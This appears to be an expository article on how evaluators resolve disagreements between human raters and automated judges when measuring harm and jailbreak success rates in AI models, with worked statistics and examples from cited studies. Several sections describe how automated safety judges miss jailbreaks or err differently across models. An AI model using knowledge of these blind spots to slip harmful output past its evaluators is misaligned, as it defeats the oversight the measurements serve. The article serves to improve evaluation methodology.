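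A model may be more useful for explaining a dispute than for deciding it. GPT-5.4 described the source of disagreement in the 20 cases that the additional physician reviewed. The physician, who did not know a model had written the descriptions, rated every one at least four out of five for accuracy, but chose a different urgency level from the model in ten cases. One patient had pupils of unequal size after a head injury. The answer depended on whether the difference was new, according to both the physician and the model, but the physician recommended the emergency department and the model recommended monitoring at home.

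### Models first, then people

Some evaluations use models for most of the labelling and reserve people for the difficult cases. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, a study of jailbreaks against 26 models. Three judge models labelled each response safe or unsafe, and their majority gave a provisional label. Human reviewers examined responses that had no majority or were flagged as uncertain. People also independently labelled a 5% sample of all responses, and two people labelled some of that sample to measure human agreement.

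The random sample gives people a chance to find errors that all three judges share, but it is small. One response from each of 26 models to each of 40 prompts would make 1,040 responses, and a 5% sample would contain 52. If the judges were unanimously wrong on 4% of responses, that sample would contain about two of these errors.

The three judges were also among the 26 models under test, so each labelled its own responses along with the others'. The other two judges could outvote it, but voting would not correct any errors about what is safe that all three shared. Judges from outside the tested group would avoid self-assessment, though they might still share errors.

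The paper doesn't make clear which disagreements went to human reviewers. With three judges and only two labels, the rule for cases without a majority would apply only when a judge failed to give a usable label. But Bisconti and colleagues also write that people adjudicated disagreements among the judges. If that includes every two-to-one split, human reviewers had much more influence on the final attack success rate of 71.3% than they would have under the majority rule alone. Another team that followed only the majority rule could get a different rate from the same responses.

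### Blind or informed adjudication

Earlier labels can sway an adjudicator, an effect psychologists call anchoring. But the earlier raters may have noticed something important, and hiding their comments would make the adjudicator more likely to miss it.

Cecil and Freedman's medical experts first judged each passage without seeing any comments. They reported an error 65% of the time, said they needed to do more research 12% of the time, and saw no error 22% of the time. After they read comments from annotators and GPT-5 and reconsidered, they reported an error 85% of the time.

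| First judgement | After the comments: error | After the comments: no error |
|---|---|---|
| Needed research | 12% of all judgements | Two passages |
| No error | 8% of all judgements | 15% of all judgements |

The comments may have supplied facts the experts lacked or drawn attention to a phrase they had read too quickly. Most of the judgements that changed from no error to error ended as minor errors, which a careful reader might easily miss. But the experts who wanted to do research almost always accepted an error after reading somebody else's claim that there was one. Cecil and Freedman recognise that a convincing but incorrect comment could have misled the experts.

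The second step could also raise the error rate but never lower it, because any error an expert reported at the first step remained an error in the final data. The comments described alleged errors, with no matching arguments that the passage was correct. A fairer test of informed adjudication would show the adjudicator both sides' reasons and let them change the label in either direction.

Linzmayer and colleagues tested how earlier labels affect a model's choices. GPT-5.4 chose an urgency level for each of the 217 disputed cases, first without any ratings and later with the physicians' ratings in the prompt. Its label changed in 70 cases, becoming more urgent in 31 and less urgent in 39. Some of these changes may be random, because the first label was the most common of five varied answers and the second came from a single run at a setting that reduces variation.

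The 70 changes had little effect on the totals. Emergency recommendations fell from 47 to 43, and no other level gained more than two cases. Almost a third of the individual labels had changed, but an evaluator who compared only the overall rates might conclude that the ratings hardly mattered. Conversely, a few changes that all go from safe to harmful would noticeably raise a low harm rate.

GPT-5.4 chose a different label from the physicians' most common one in 77 of the 165 cases where one label had the most votes, so it did not simply copy them. But this doesn't show whether the ratings helped or misled it, because nobody knows the correct answers to those cases.

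To test whether false ratings could mislead GPT-5.4, the researchers took 40 cases on which all five physicians had agreed and gave it invented ratings that made the cases look disputed. GPT-5.4 chose the physicians' original label in 14 of the 20 emergencies and 18 of the 20 cases that needed only monitoring at home. In the other six emergencies, it chose a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours five times and monitoring at home once, instead of the emergency department.

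The researchers concluded that the model relied mainly on the case itself, but that the false ratings influenced some of its mistakes. They did not compare these results with the model's answers to the same 40 cases without ratings, so some of the eight errors might have happened anyway. The experiment is also weak evidence of how people would react, but the method would work for human adjudicators of harm. An evaluator could mix in some responses with well-established labels, attach false earlier labels to a random half of them, and compare error rates between the two halves.

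Whether the adjudicator saw an earlier verdict also affects what their agreement means. When a clinician approves a verdict they have been shown, Fox and colleagues call it an endorsement, because it shows only that the clinician did not object. They count a judgement as a measurement only if the clinician made it without seeing the verdict. A report that an expert "confirmed" 95% of a model's harm labels could refer to endorsements or measurements.

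In Lambros and Wilson's procedure, the reviewer labelled each incident from its text, then saw the three models' votes before making a final decision. This lets the reviewer use the earlier labels without losing the independent judgement. For harm labels, the second step could also show the earlier raters' reasons. The adjudicator should see the user's request at both steps, because a response can be hard to interpret without it, but does not need to know which model wrote the response or which defence was active. An evaluator who saves the adjudicator's initial and final labels can calculate the harm rate from each and count how many decisions changed in each direction.

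## How does dispute resolution affect the checking of automated judges?

Most published attack success rates come from automated judges, because evaluations produce far more responses than people can read. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is a test of frontier models' safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI. It began with 1,500 jailbreaks, each run on 40 harmful requests against four models, which produced 240,000 responses. People labelled 600 responses to check the judge.

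Evaluators use a small human-labelled set like this to estimate how often the judge is right. Disputes in this set may be between two human raters, or between a human and the judge. If evaluators handle them badly, the error carries over to every rate the judge produces.

### Dropping the responses that people dispute

Suppose two people label 200 responses, and an adjudicator settles the 30 on which they disagree. The evaluator then compares the automated judge's labels with the final human labels.

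| | Responses | Judge matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 170 | 160 | 94.1% |
| Adjudicator decided | 30 | 17 | 56.7% |
| All | 200 | 177 | 88.5% |

An evaluator who drops the disputed responses reports that the judge matches the human label 94.1% of the time, which means it differs on about one response in 17. Over all 200 responses, it differs on about one in nine. Bosco and Srinivasan's figure of 94.8% for their judge also covers only the responses on which their two raters agreed.

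The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes the same problem in medicine, where it is called spectrum bias. If a study includes only very healthy and severely ill patients, a test looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where many patients fall in between.

One reason to drop disputed responses is that the adjudicator's labels may be poor. If the adjudicator had decided the 30 disputes by coin flip, even a perfect judge would match only about 15 of those labels. The 88.5% measures agreement with the final labels, so it could understate the judge's accuracy. But the judge still has to label ambiguous responses when it scores a model, and the 94.1% does not measure how well it does so.

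### Re-examining only the judge's mismatches

Other evaluators collect one human label per response, compare it with the judge's, and re-examine only the mismatches. Suppose the judge matches 170 of 200 human labels, or 85.0%. A reviewer looks at the 30 mismatches and sides with the judge on 15. The evaluator corrects those 15 human labels and reports agreement of 185 out of 200, or 92.5%.

Nobody has rechecked the 170 matches. If the judge and the human were both wrong on 10 of them, the judge was right on 175 responses and its true accuracy is 87.5%. The original estimate of 85.0% would then be closer to the true figure than the revised 92.5%.

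Let w be the number of mismatches that the reviewer decides in the judge's favour, and b the number of matches where the judge and the human were both wrong. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the revised count of correct judgements is too high by b, and the original count differs from the true count by w − b. Revision therefore improves the estimate only if b is less than half of w. In the example, b is 10 and half of w is 7.5, so revision makes the estimate worse.

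This is the "discrepant resolution" that the FDA warns against, with the judge as the new test and the human labels as the existing one. In the agency's example of 220 patients, resolving the disputes moved the measured disease rate closer to the truth but moved the new test's measured sensitivity further from it.

| New test compared with | Positive cases it detects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The existing test | 40 of 44 | 90.9% |
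| The existing test, after resolution | 45 of 46 (calculated) | 97.8% |
| The truth | 44 of 51 | 86.3% |

Resolution makes the new test look better because the new test's results determine which of the existing test's results are rechecked. Similarly, when reviewers recheck only the human labels that disagree with an automated judge, they miss the mistaken labels that agree with it. Agreement can then rise or stay the same, but it can't fall.

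Resolution can give a more accurate result than leaving the human labels alone. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite an example in which errors in the existing test make a new test with a sensitivity of 98% appear to have one of 67.1%. They show that either the original or the resolved figure can be closer to the truth. In their own invented example, the new test's sensitivity is 90% measured against the existing test and 95.6% estimated from an error-free third test. Resolving only the mismatches would have given 98.6% (calculated), which is too high but closer to 95.6% than the original 90%.

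The 95.6% comes from applying the third test to random samples of both matches and mismatches, then scaling up the results. In the 200-response example, an evaluator could re-examine 34 of the 170 matches and all 30 mismatches. Finding two shared errors among the 34 would suggest 10 among the 170, and an accuracy of 87.5%. Because the sample is so small, a 95% interval for the shared errors among the 170 runs from about 3 to 32, so the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. That range is uncomfortably wide, but the 92.5% figure assumes there are no shared errors at all.

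The FDA advises researchers who resolve mismatches to publish the original comparison unchanged, with the third test's results beside it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) kept the original and reviewed results separate when comparing an inexpensive judge called JEV with GPT-6. The researchers measured accuracy against the benchmarks' supplied labels. In a subset of 990 items, people who did not know which judge had given which answer reviewed every label that either judge disputed. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of factual and logical correctness, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 disputed items and with JEV on one. This is good evidence that GPT-6 was the better judge of those items, but it cannot show how often both judges and the benchmark were wrong together.

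Evaluators can avoid favouring the automated judge by settling disputes between human annotators before they look at the judge's verdicts. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) did this in a study of models that answer questions as if they had seen an image they were never given. Two annotators labelled the answers without seeing the automated judges' verdicts, and a third person settled their 99 disagreements. The verdicts did not affect which labels were reviewed, so the review could lower a judge's measured accuracy as easily as raise it.

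### The AI Security Leaderboard's 600 labels

Timm and colleagues re-examined only the mismatches and published enough detail to show what changed. Their automated judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response on compliance with the request, relevance to the attacker's goal, and the share of expected harmful details it contained. The judge counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores reached their thresholds. Such a strict rule tends to produce few false alarms and many misses.

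Five members of FAR.AI's red team divided up the 600 responses, so each response had one main human label. The judge's verdict differed from that label in 84 cases. Reviewers relabelled all 84 from the request and response alone, without seeing the original label or the judge's verdict, and agreed with the judge in 18.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 86.0% (calculated) | 89.0% |
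| Safe responses flagged as jailbreaks | 10/340 (2.9%) | 8/354 (2.3%) |
| Jailbreaks missed, all domains | 74/260 (28.5%) | 58/246 (23.6%) |
| Missed in biology | 21/61 (34.4%) | 20/60 (33.3%) |
| Missed in explosives | 19/56 (33.9%) | 14/52 (26.9%) |
| Missed in radiological and nuclear | 19/56 (33.9%) | 11/48 (22.9%) |
| Missed in chemistry | 10/43 (23.3%) | 8/42 (19.0%) |
| Missed in cyber | 5/44 (11.4%) | 5/44 (11.4%) |

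Before the review, the judge missed about a third of the jailbreaks in three domains. Afterwards, biology stood out with the highest miss rate. The samples are small, so this ranking may be unreliable. The 95% intervals for the final miss rates overlap, running from 22.7% to 45.9% for biology and from 13.3% to 36.5% for radiological and nuclear threats.

The reviewers did not relabel the 516 responses on which the judge and the human agreed. They decided 18 of the disagreements in the judge's favour, which raised its score from 86.0% to 89.0%. The higher figure is closer to the judge's true accuracy only if the judge and the human were both wrong on fewer than nine of the 516.

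A second person had labelled 120 of the 600 responses to measure human agreement, but those labels did not affect the main ones. The kappa of 0.80 implies that the two labellers disagreed on roughly 10% of the 120. If people err independently and equally often in both directions, each labeller is wrong about 5% of the time, or on about 31 of the 600 main labels. The review changed 18, which would leave about 13 wrong labels among the matches and a true accuracy of about 87%. This rough estimate suggests that the review may have overcorrected. Blind relabelling of a random sample of the matches would show whether it did.

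The review also lowered the human-measured attack success rate for GPT-5.5 from 5% to 0% in a random sample of 100 responses. The labellers had marked five of the responses as jailbroken, while the judge had marked all five as safe. The review changed all five human labels to "not jailbroken". Nobody re-examined the 93 responses that the labellers and the judge had both marked as safe.

The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal only if the judge finds success on at least 75% of a domain's requests, which is 54 of 72 in the final stage. If the judge missed a third of biology successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 48 and fail to qualify. Missed successes could be part of the reason random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four latest models.

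Jailbreaks the judge missed are unlikely to be the whole reason. A strong jailbreak probably draws fuller answers, which are easier to recognise than the average success in the validation sample. Ten expert-designed jailbreaks did reach the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than the judge detected.

### Correcting the judge's rate

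An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can correct the rate it reports. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, the same quantity as a human rater's sensitivity. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly safe responses that it labels harmful. The observed harm rate combines the two:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

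Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The result depends on whether the evaluator included disputed responses when measuring the error rates. In an invented set of 360 labelled responses, 60 are disputed.

| | Truly harmful | Judge says harmful | TPR | Truly safe | Judge says harmful | FPR |
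|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 200 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Disputed | 40 | 17 | 0.43 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| All | 140 | 112 | 0.80 | 220 | 11 | 0.05 |

Suppose the judge then labels 30% of a model's responses harmful. The error rates from agreed responses give a corrected rate of (0.30 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or 29.3%. The error rates from all responses give (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 33.3%. An evaluator who drops disputes would conclude that the judge's 30% is slightly too high, when it is too low.

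For a safer model, the error goes the other way. If the judge labels 6% of responses harmful, correcting with the agreed-only error rates gives an estimated true rate of 3.3%, while correcting with the error rates from all responses gives 1.3%. The two estimates are equal when the judge labels about 14% of responses harmful. Above that, dropping disputes makes the model look safer than it is, because the evaluator overlooks many of the judge's misses. Below it, the model looks more harmful than it is, because the overlooked false alarms matter more.

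The correction can also fail at low rates. If the judge labels 2% of responses harmful and its estimated FPR is 5%, the formula gives −4%. A negative result means sampling error has distorted one of the rates, or the judge has a lower FPR on this model's responses than on the validation set.

An automated judge still needs a correction even when it agrees closely with human labels. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, checked their judge on 375 responses, with none excluded, against the majority label of three people. The three saw neither the model's name nor the automated scores. The judge matched the majority on 344 responses (91.7%), but it flagged 12 of 135 safe responses (8.9%) and missed 19 of 240 successful attacks (7.9%).

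Those errors nearly cancelled out, so the judge's total of 233 successes was close to the human total of 240. They would not cancel out for a safer model. If 5% of its responses were truly harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would label about 13% as harmful.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, two automated judges each found about 96% of the answers that people had labelled as errors. However, the judges' labels gave error rates of 39.0% and 49.0%, compared with 24.6% from the adjudicated human labels. The published figures imply false-positive rates of about 21% and 34%.

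How evaluators choose the responses to label also affects the correction. For the two models that were easier to jailbreak, Timm and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and not flagged. This gave them enough successful jailbreaks to study, but the sample's miss rate depends on the mix they chose. After review, 188 of 194 flagged responses were true jailbreaks, as were 58 of 206 unflagged ones (calculated).

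If the judge had flagged 30% of the responses from which the researchers drew this sample, the true harm rate would be about 0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.28, or 49%. Putting the sample's TPR and FPR into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give only 36%, because the formula requires error rates from a random sample or from one reweighted to be representative. When evaluators choose responses by the judge's verdict, they should instead calculate the truly harmful share for each verdict and weight it by how often the judge gives that verdict across all the responses.

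### When the judge errs differently on different models

A judge's average error rates can be accurate and still mislead a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems with different measured success rates. The published figures imply the error rates below.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
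| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 38% | 62% |

Correcting each system with its own error rates removes the false difference. Correcting both with the average rates (TPR 0.83, FPR 0.23) widens it from 14 points to 23. The formula divides by TPR minus FPR, which is 0.60 here, so any difference that the average rates don't explain gets larger.

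Automated judges err differently from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Judges' errors can also depend on the attack method. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may draw confused replies, which some judges count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method.

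Dropping disputed responses can hide these differences even when an evaluator reports each model separately. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of agreed responses and 57% of disputed ones, and that people dispute 5% of one model's responses and 25% of another's. The judge's accuracy is then 95% for both models if the evaluator drops disputed responses, but 93% for the first and 86% for the second if the evaluator includes them.

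Timm and colleagues broke their results down by model. After review, the judge had missed 24.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's jailbreaks and 23.0% of Grok 4.3's, and its false-positive rates were 4.6% and 3.0%. They conclude that errors of this size don't affect comparisons between models, which seems fair for these two. The reviewed sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate for those models can't be estimated from it. The check also predates Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, three of the four models in the leaderboard's main comparison. If the newer models write different kinds of partial answers, the judge's error rates on them could also differ.

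## What if a dispute shows that harm was not clearly defined?

An evaluator can count the mistakes of a rater or an automated judge only if each response has a correct label. Some disputed responses may not have one. The labelling guide may not specify whether that kind of response is harmful, or two raters may interpret the guide the same way and still disagree about what hurts people.

### Three causes of a dispute

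Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreements about safety labels by cause. A rater may have misunderstood the task or made a mistake, the rule may be ambiguous, or the raters' different values or experiences may lead them to different views of what is harmful.

| Cause | Useful response | What a third rater accomplishes |
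|---|---|---|
| A slip or misunderstanding | Correct the label, and check the rater's other labels | Corrects the error, unless they make the same one |
| A gap in the rule | Write the missing rule, and relabel every response it affects | Makes a ruling on one response |
| A difference in values or experience | Decide whose views the rate should represent, and report the split | Casts the deciding vote |

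A dispute contains an error to correct, in the ordinary sense, only if a rater made a slip or misunderstood something. But a third rater gives every dispute a final label, so readers can't tell from the adjudicated labels which disputes involved a mistake.

Examples of all three causes come from DICES, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports judgements of the chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations, keeping those of 104 raters in the US. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, even when the reply was harmless. A third rater could correct such a label, but the first rater would keep making the mistake until somebody explained the task again.

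### Gaps in the rule

Other DICES raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. In the examples Oesterling and colleagues give, the expert label for these replies is "safe". Oesterling and colleagues think the raters who objected to a change of subject had a point, because the instructions don't specify whether changing the subject is an adequate response.

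Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a study in which government institutes tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Annotators could not always agree on whether a task was malicious. One open question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The answer can reverse the label, because an agent passes a malicious task only by refusing outright, but fails an ordinary task by refusing. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for such tasks before labelling begins.

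Sometimes the guide requires a single label to answer two questions. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, describes a model that refused to reveal a dummy secret but repeated the secret while explaining its refusal. Two raters could disagree about whether that response is safe even if neither missed anything. If they recorded separately whether the model complied and whether the secret appeared, they would probably agree on both.

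A third rater who rules on disputed responses one at a time leaves harm undefined, so similar responses can end up with different labels. Suppose a model changes the subject in 40 of 1,000 responses, and each of two raters decides by coin flip whether each one is harmful. On average, they will both call 10 harmful, both call 10 safe and disagree on the other 20. If the third rater considers every change of subject harmful, the final count is 30. Adjudication therefore adds 3 percentage points to the harm rate, whereas a written rule applied to all 40 would add either 4 or 0.

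Whoever writes the missing rule should not know which model it would favour. One of Reynolds's test prompts told models to follow "the previous instruction" after giving two that conflicted. He expected the models to point out the ambiguity, but all three picked an instruction, and not all picked the same one. Reynolds now suspects that asking for clarification was not the only defensible answer. He left the expected answer unchanged because he had already seen the outputs, and he plans a review by people who have not.

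### Differences in values or experience

A clearer guide may only move the disagreement from the raters to the guide's writers. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values. For example, if the writers decided that changing the subject is safe, they would overrule the raters who think it lets a harmful remark pass.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a DICES conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence may have made Black raters more sensitive to lynching.

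Both groups may have understood the reply correctly, but if the first two raters disagreed, the choice of third rater could decide the label. Suppose a tenth of a model's responses divided people like this. Two raters picked from the whole pool would disagree on about half of those responses, so choosing third raters from one group instead of the other would change the adjudicated harm rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

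The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and it had so few raters that the calculated 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 points. Across 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on ratings after controlling for other characteristics. Combinations of the two mattered more. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". If a rater pool is balanced by race alone, the harm rate could therefore still depend on the mix of men and women within each group. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but its text and a figure caption contradict each other on the direction.

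Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. Millennial raters, for example, were more likely than older raters to object when the chatbot answered a flat-earth claim with kind words and a change of subject. They do not claim that demographic identity causes such differences, and they warn against using group results to predict an individual's views. A single third rater therefore can't represent their whole demographic group.

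On 34% of the 350 conversations, the crowd's majority label also differed from the label given by the experts who write the guidelines. In 30% of the conversations, only the expert chose unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did, so the experts' labels give a harm rate 26 percentage points higher. This gap does not necessarily reflect different values, because experts who know the guidelines well may notice violations that other people miss.

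### Telling the causes apart

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. Even small error rates add up on their form, which has 16 safety questions and counts a conversation as unsafe if the rater answers "yes" to any of them. A rater with an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would mark about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

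Removing unreliable raters carries the opposite risk. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who worked unusually fast or slowly, often repeated the same answer, or disagreed with others exceptionally often, then inspected their answers before excluding anyone. Frequent disagreement can be a sign of carelessness, but a rater with a sincere minority view would also disagree often.

An evaluator could ask raters to explain their labels, but that takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's implicit rules from their labels:

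1. A language model lists safety-related concepts, such as a mention of ammunition, and the researchers merge similar ones.
2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, without deciding whether they are harmful.
3. A simple model finds combinations of concepts that predict when a particular rater says "unsafe".
4. The researchers compare one rater's combinations with another's, or with those that predict the expert labels.

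In a test with a known answer, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. For five ordinary model annotators, the inferred combinations predicted between 71% and 83% of labels. That is accurate enough to suggest how two raters generally differ, but not to establish why they disagreed about a particular response.

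The same five models labelled responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances from the BeaverTails dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. Oesterling and colleagues infer that human raters would probably disagree more, because earlier studies found that people disagree about safety more than models do. Extrapolating from the models' disagreements, they estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data, but they did not have people do so. The harm rate could change much less, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

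Another approach is to ask raters to select every label they consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "response set" and compares it with the usual "forced choice" of one option. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "harmful", 30% accept only "safe" and 40% accept both. If three-quarters of this last group choose "harmful" when they have to pick one, 60% of all the labels will be harmful. If only a quarter do, 40% will be, so the majority label changes even though everyone finds the same options reasonable.

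Response sets also give some evidence about the cause of a dispute. If most raters accept both labels, the guide probably leaves the case open. If half accept only "harmful" and half only "safe", the two groups may have different values, or each may be sure of a different reading of the guide. Asking raters how they read the rule could help separate those explanations.

### Reporting the fraction of raters who see harm

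When a dispute reflects a real difference of opinion, an evaluator can report the split instead of settling it. For each response, the evaluator divides the number of raters who call it harmful by the number who labelled it, then averages the results:

mean fraction = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Here fᵢ is the fraction of raters who call response i harmful, and N is the number of responses.

If four of ten raters call a response harmful, the majority label is 0 and the mean fraction is 0.4. The majority label also depends on which raters the evaluator asked. Three raters picked at random from these ten would produce a harmful majority one time in three.

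In the next example, ten raters label 100 responses from each of three models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten raters say harmful | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Six of ten say harmful | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Four of ten say harmful | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Nobody says harmful | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Harm rate by majority label | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean fraction | 20% | 36% | 12% |

The majority label gives all three models the same harm rate, although model 2 wrote 40 responses that four raters in ten considered harmful. The mean fraction of raters who consider a response harmful separates the models, but it can also hide differences. It is 40% if all raters consider the same 40 of a model's 100 responses harmful, and also if four raters in ten consider every response harmful. Showing how many responses fall at each fraction, as in the table, would distinguish these cases.

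With only two raters, averaging the fraction who label each item harmful counts every dispute as half harmful. For *DisaBench*, this would give a harm rate of 26.4% (calculated), compared with 23.6% after the fifth rater's decisions.

The mean fraction is a poor choice if most disputes come from rater mistakes, because its expected value equals a single rater's harm rate. In the earlier example of raters who are right 90% of the time, that rate was 26% instead of the true 20%, and adding raters would not reduce the gap. If errors were independent, the harm rate from majority labels would approach 20% as the number of raters grew. Majority voting can remove random mistakes, but it also removes sincere minority views.

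### The case for a single label

A developer has to release a model or hold it back, and a content filter has to block a response or let it through. A pass mark such as "no more than 2% harmful" also requires a count of harmful responses. Some disputes also have a factual answer. If nine raters call a synthesis route harmless and a tenth, a chemist, sees that it would work, recording only that 0.1 of the raters called it harmful reduces the chemist's knowledge to a minority opinion.

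A single label does not show which raters were outvoted. For most demographic groups in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found combinations of concepts that identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. In the majority labels, those conversations look the same as ones nobody objected to, so a developer who sees only those labels cannot tell that the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

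An evaluator can still make yes-or-no decisions from the fractions by choosing a cutoff, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision. With a cutoff of 50%, the response that split raters 4 to 6 counts as safe. With a cutoff of 30%, it counts as harmful, and the harm rate for model 2 in the table rises from 20% to 60% while the rates for the other two models stay at 20%. A developer more worried about releasing harmful responses than about blocking acceptable ones could choose the lower cutoff. Evaluators need the fractions to make this choice, and they cannot recover them from majority labels.

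Oesterling and colleagues suggest another way to include minority views, by adding the inferred rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. Because the rules can only mark a text unsafe, adding more could raise the harm rate but not lower it. A group that considered the majority too strict would therefore gain nothing.

### "Unsure" and "not applicable"

Neither "unsure" nor "not applicable" means that a rater judged the behaviour safe. A rater who answers "unsure" may think both labels are reasonable or may lack the knowledge to choose. "Not applicable" usually means there is nothing to judge, perhaps because the software failed before an agent could do anything safe or harmful.

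In the lynching conversation, the fraction of raters who saw harm is 59% if the eight unsure raters stay in the total and 64% if the evaluator drops them. Across the 350 conversations, about 6% of ratings were unsure.

Seah and colleagues used the label "NA" when a case fitted none of their descriptions of a pass or failure, for example after a technical fault. They excluded these cases from the denominator when they measured how often automated judges disagreed with people, partly because the judges could not choose NA. But they defined the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks, so an NA lowers that rate as much as a failure does.

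Suppose an agent attempts 156 tasks, the number in the study for each agent and language, and the annotators record 70 passes, 66 failures and 20 NAs. The pass rate is 44.9% with the NAs in the denominator and 51.5% without them. A reader who saw only the 44.9% and assumed that every task that didn't pass was a failure would put the failure rate at 55.1% instead of 42.3%. Seah and colleagues also noticed that some annotators forced a pass or fail label where others more readily chose NA, so two annotators could agree on what the agent did and still report different pass rates.

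Reynolds proposes keeping unresolved cases in the dataset. In his procedure, an adjudicator first decides whether the raters disagreed because of a labelling mistake, missing context, a badly worded item or a conflict in the definition itself, and then assigns a final label. A case that still has no stable label remains as an example of "diagnostic ambiguity". Reynolds has not yet tried this on disagreements between people, because he labelled all 54 responses in his pilot himself.

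An evaluator who adopted the procedure would still have to choose a denominator. If 20 of 200 responses are harmful, 170 are safe and 10 are unresolved, the harm rate is 10.5% without the unresolved responses and 10% with them. Keeping them also lets readers see that the guide did not settle 5% of the responses.

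## How should a limited adjudication budget be spent and reported?

An evaluator who only wants a harm rate can send a third rater a random sample of the disputes instead of all of them. That sample is enough to estimate q, the harmful share of disputes.

Suppose two raters label 1,000 responses. They agree that 40 are harmful and 860 are safe, and they disagree on the other 100. The agreed-only rate is 40/900, or 4.4%. A third rater labels 40 of the disputed responses, picked at random, and calls 16 of them harmful, so q is 16/40, or 0.4. About 40 of the 100 disputed responses are therefore harmful, and the adjudicated rate is (40 + 40) / 1,000, or 8.0%.

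A different random 40 might have contained 13 or 19 harmful responses. If the third rater labels n of the D disputes, the standard error of q is

SE(q) = √[ q(1 − q)/n × (1 − n/D) ] = √[ 0.4 × 0.6/40 × (1 − 40/100) ] = 0.06

The factor 1 − n/D is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the error because only 60 disputes remain unsettled, and it reaches zero if the third rater labels all 100. Disputes make up a tenth of the responses, so the standard error of the harm rate is a tenth of 0.06, or 0.6 percentage points.

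Labelling the other 60 disputes would remove that error but leave the error from collecting only 1,000 responses. At this harm rate, the total error would fall only from about 1.0 point to about 0.9, so the extra labels would barely improve the estimate of the model's harm rate. They are worth buying if somebody will use the individual labels, for example to train a classifier or check an automated judge.

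### Auditing the responses that nobody disputed

The adjudicator now reads a random 100 of the 860 agreed-safe responses and finds that 2 are harmful. Two per cent of 860 is about 17 responses, which raises the estimated harm rate by 1.7 points to 9.7%. The standard error of that addition is

0.86 × √[ 0.02 × 0.98/100 × (1 − 100/860) ] = 1.1 percentage points

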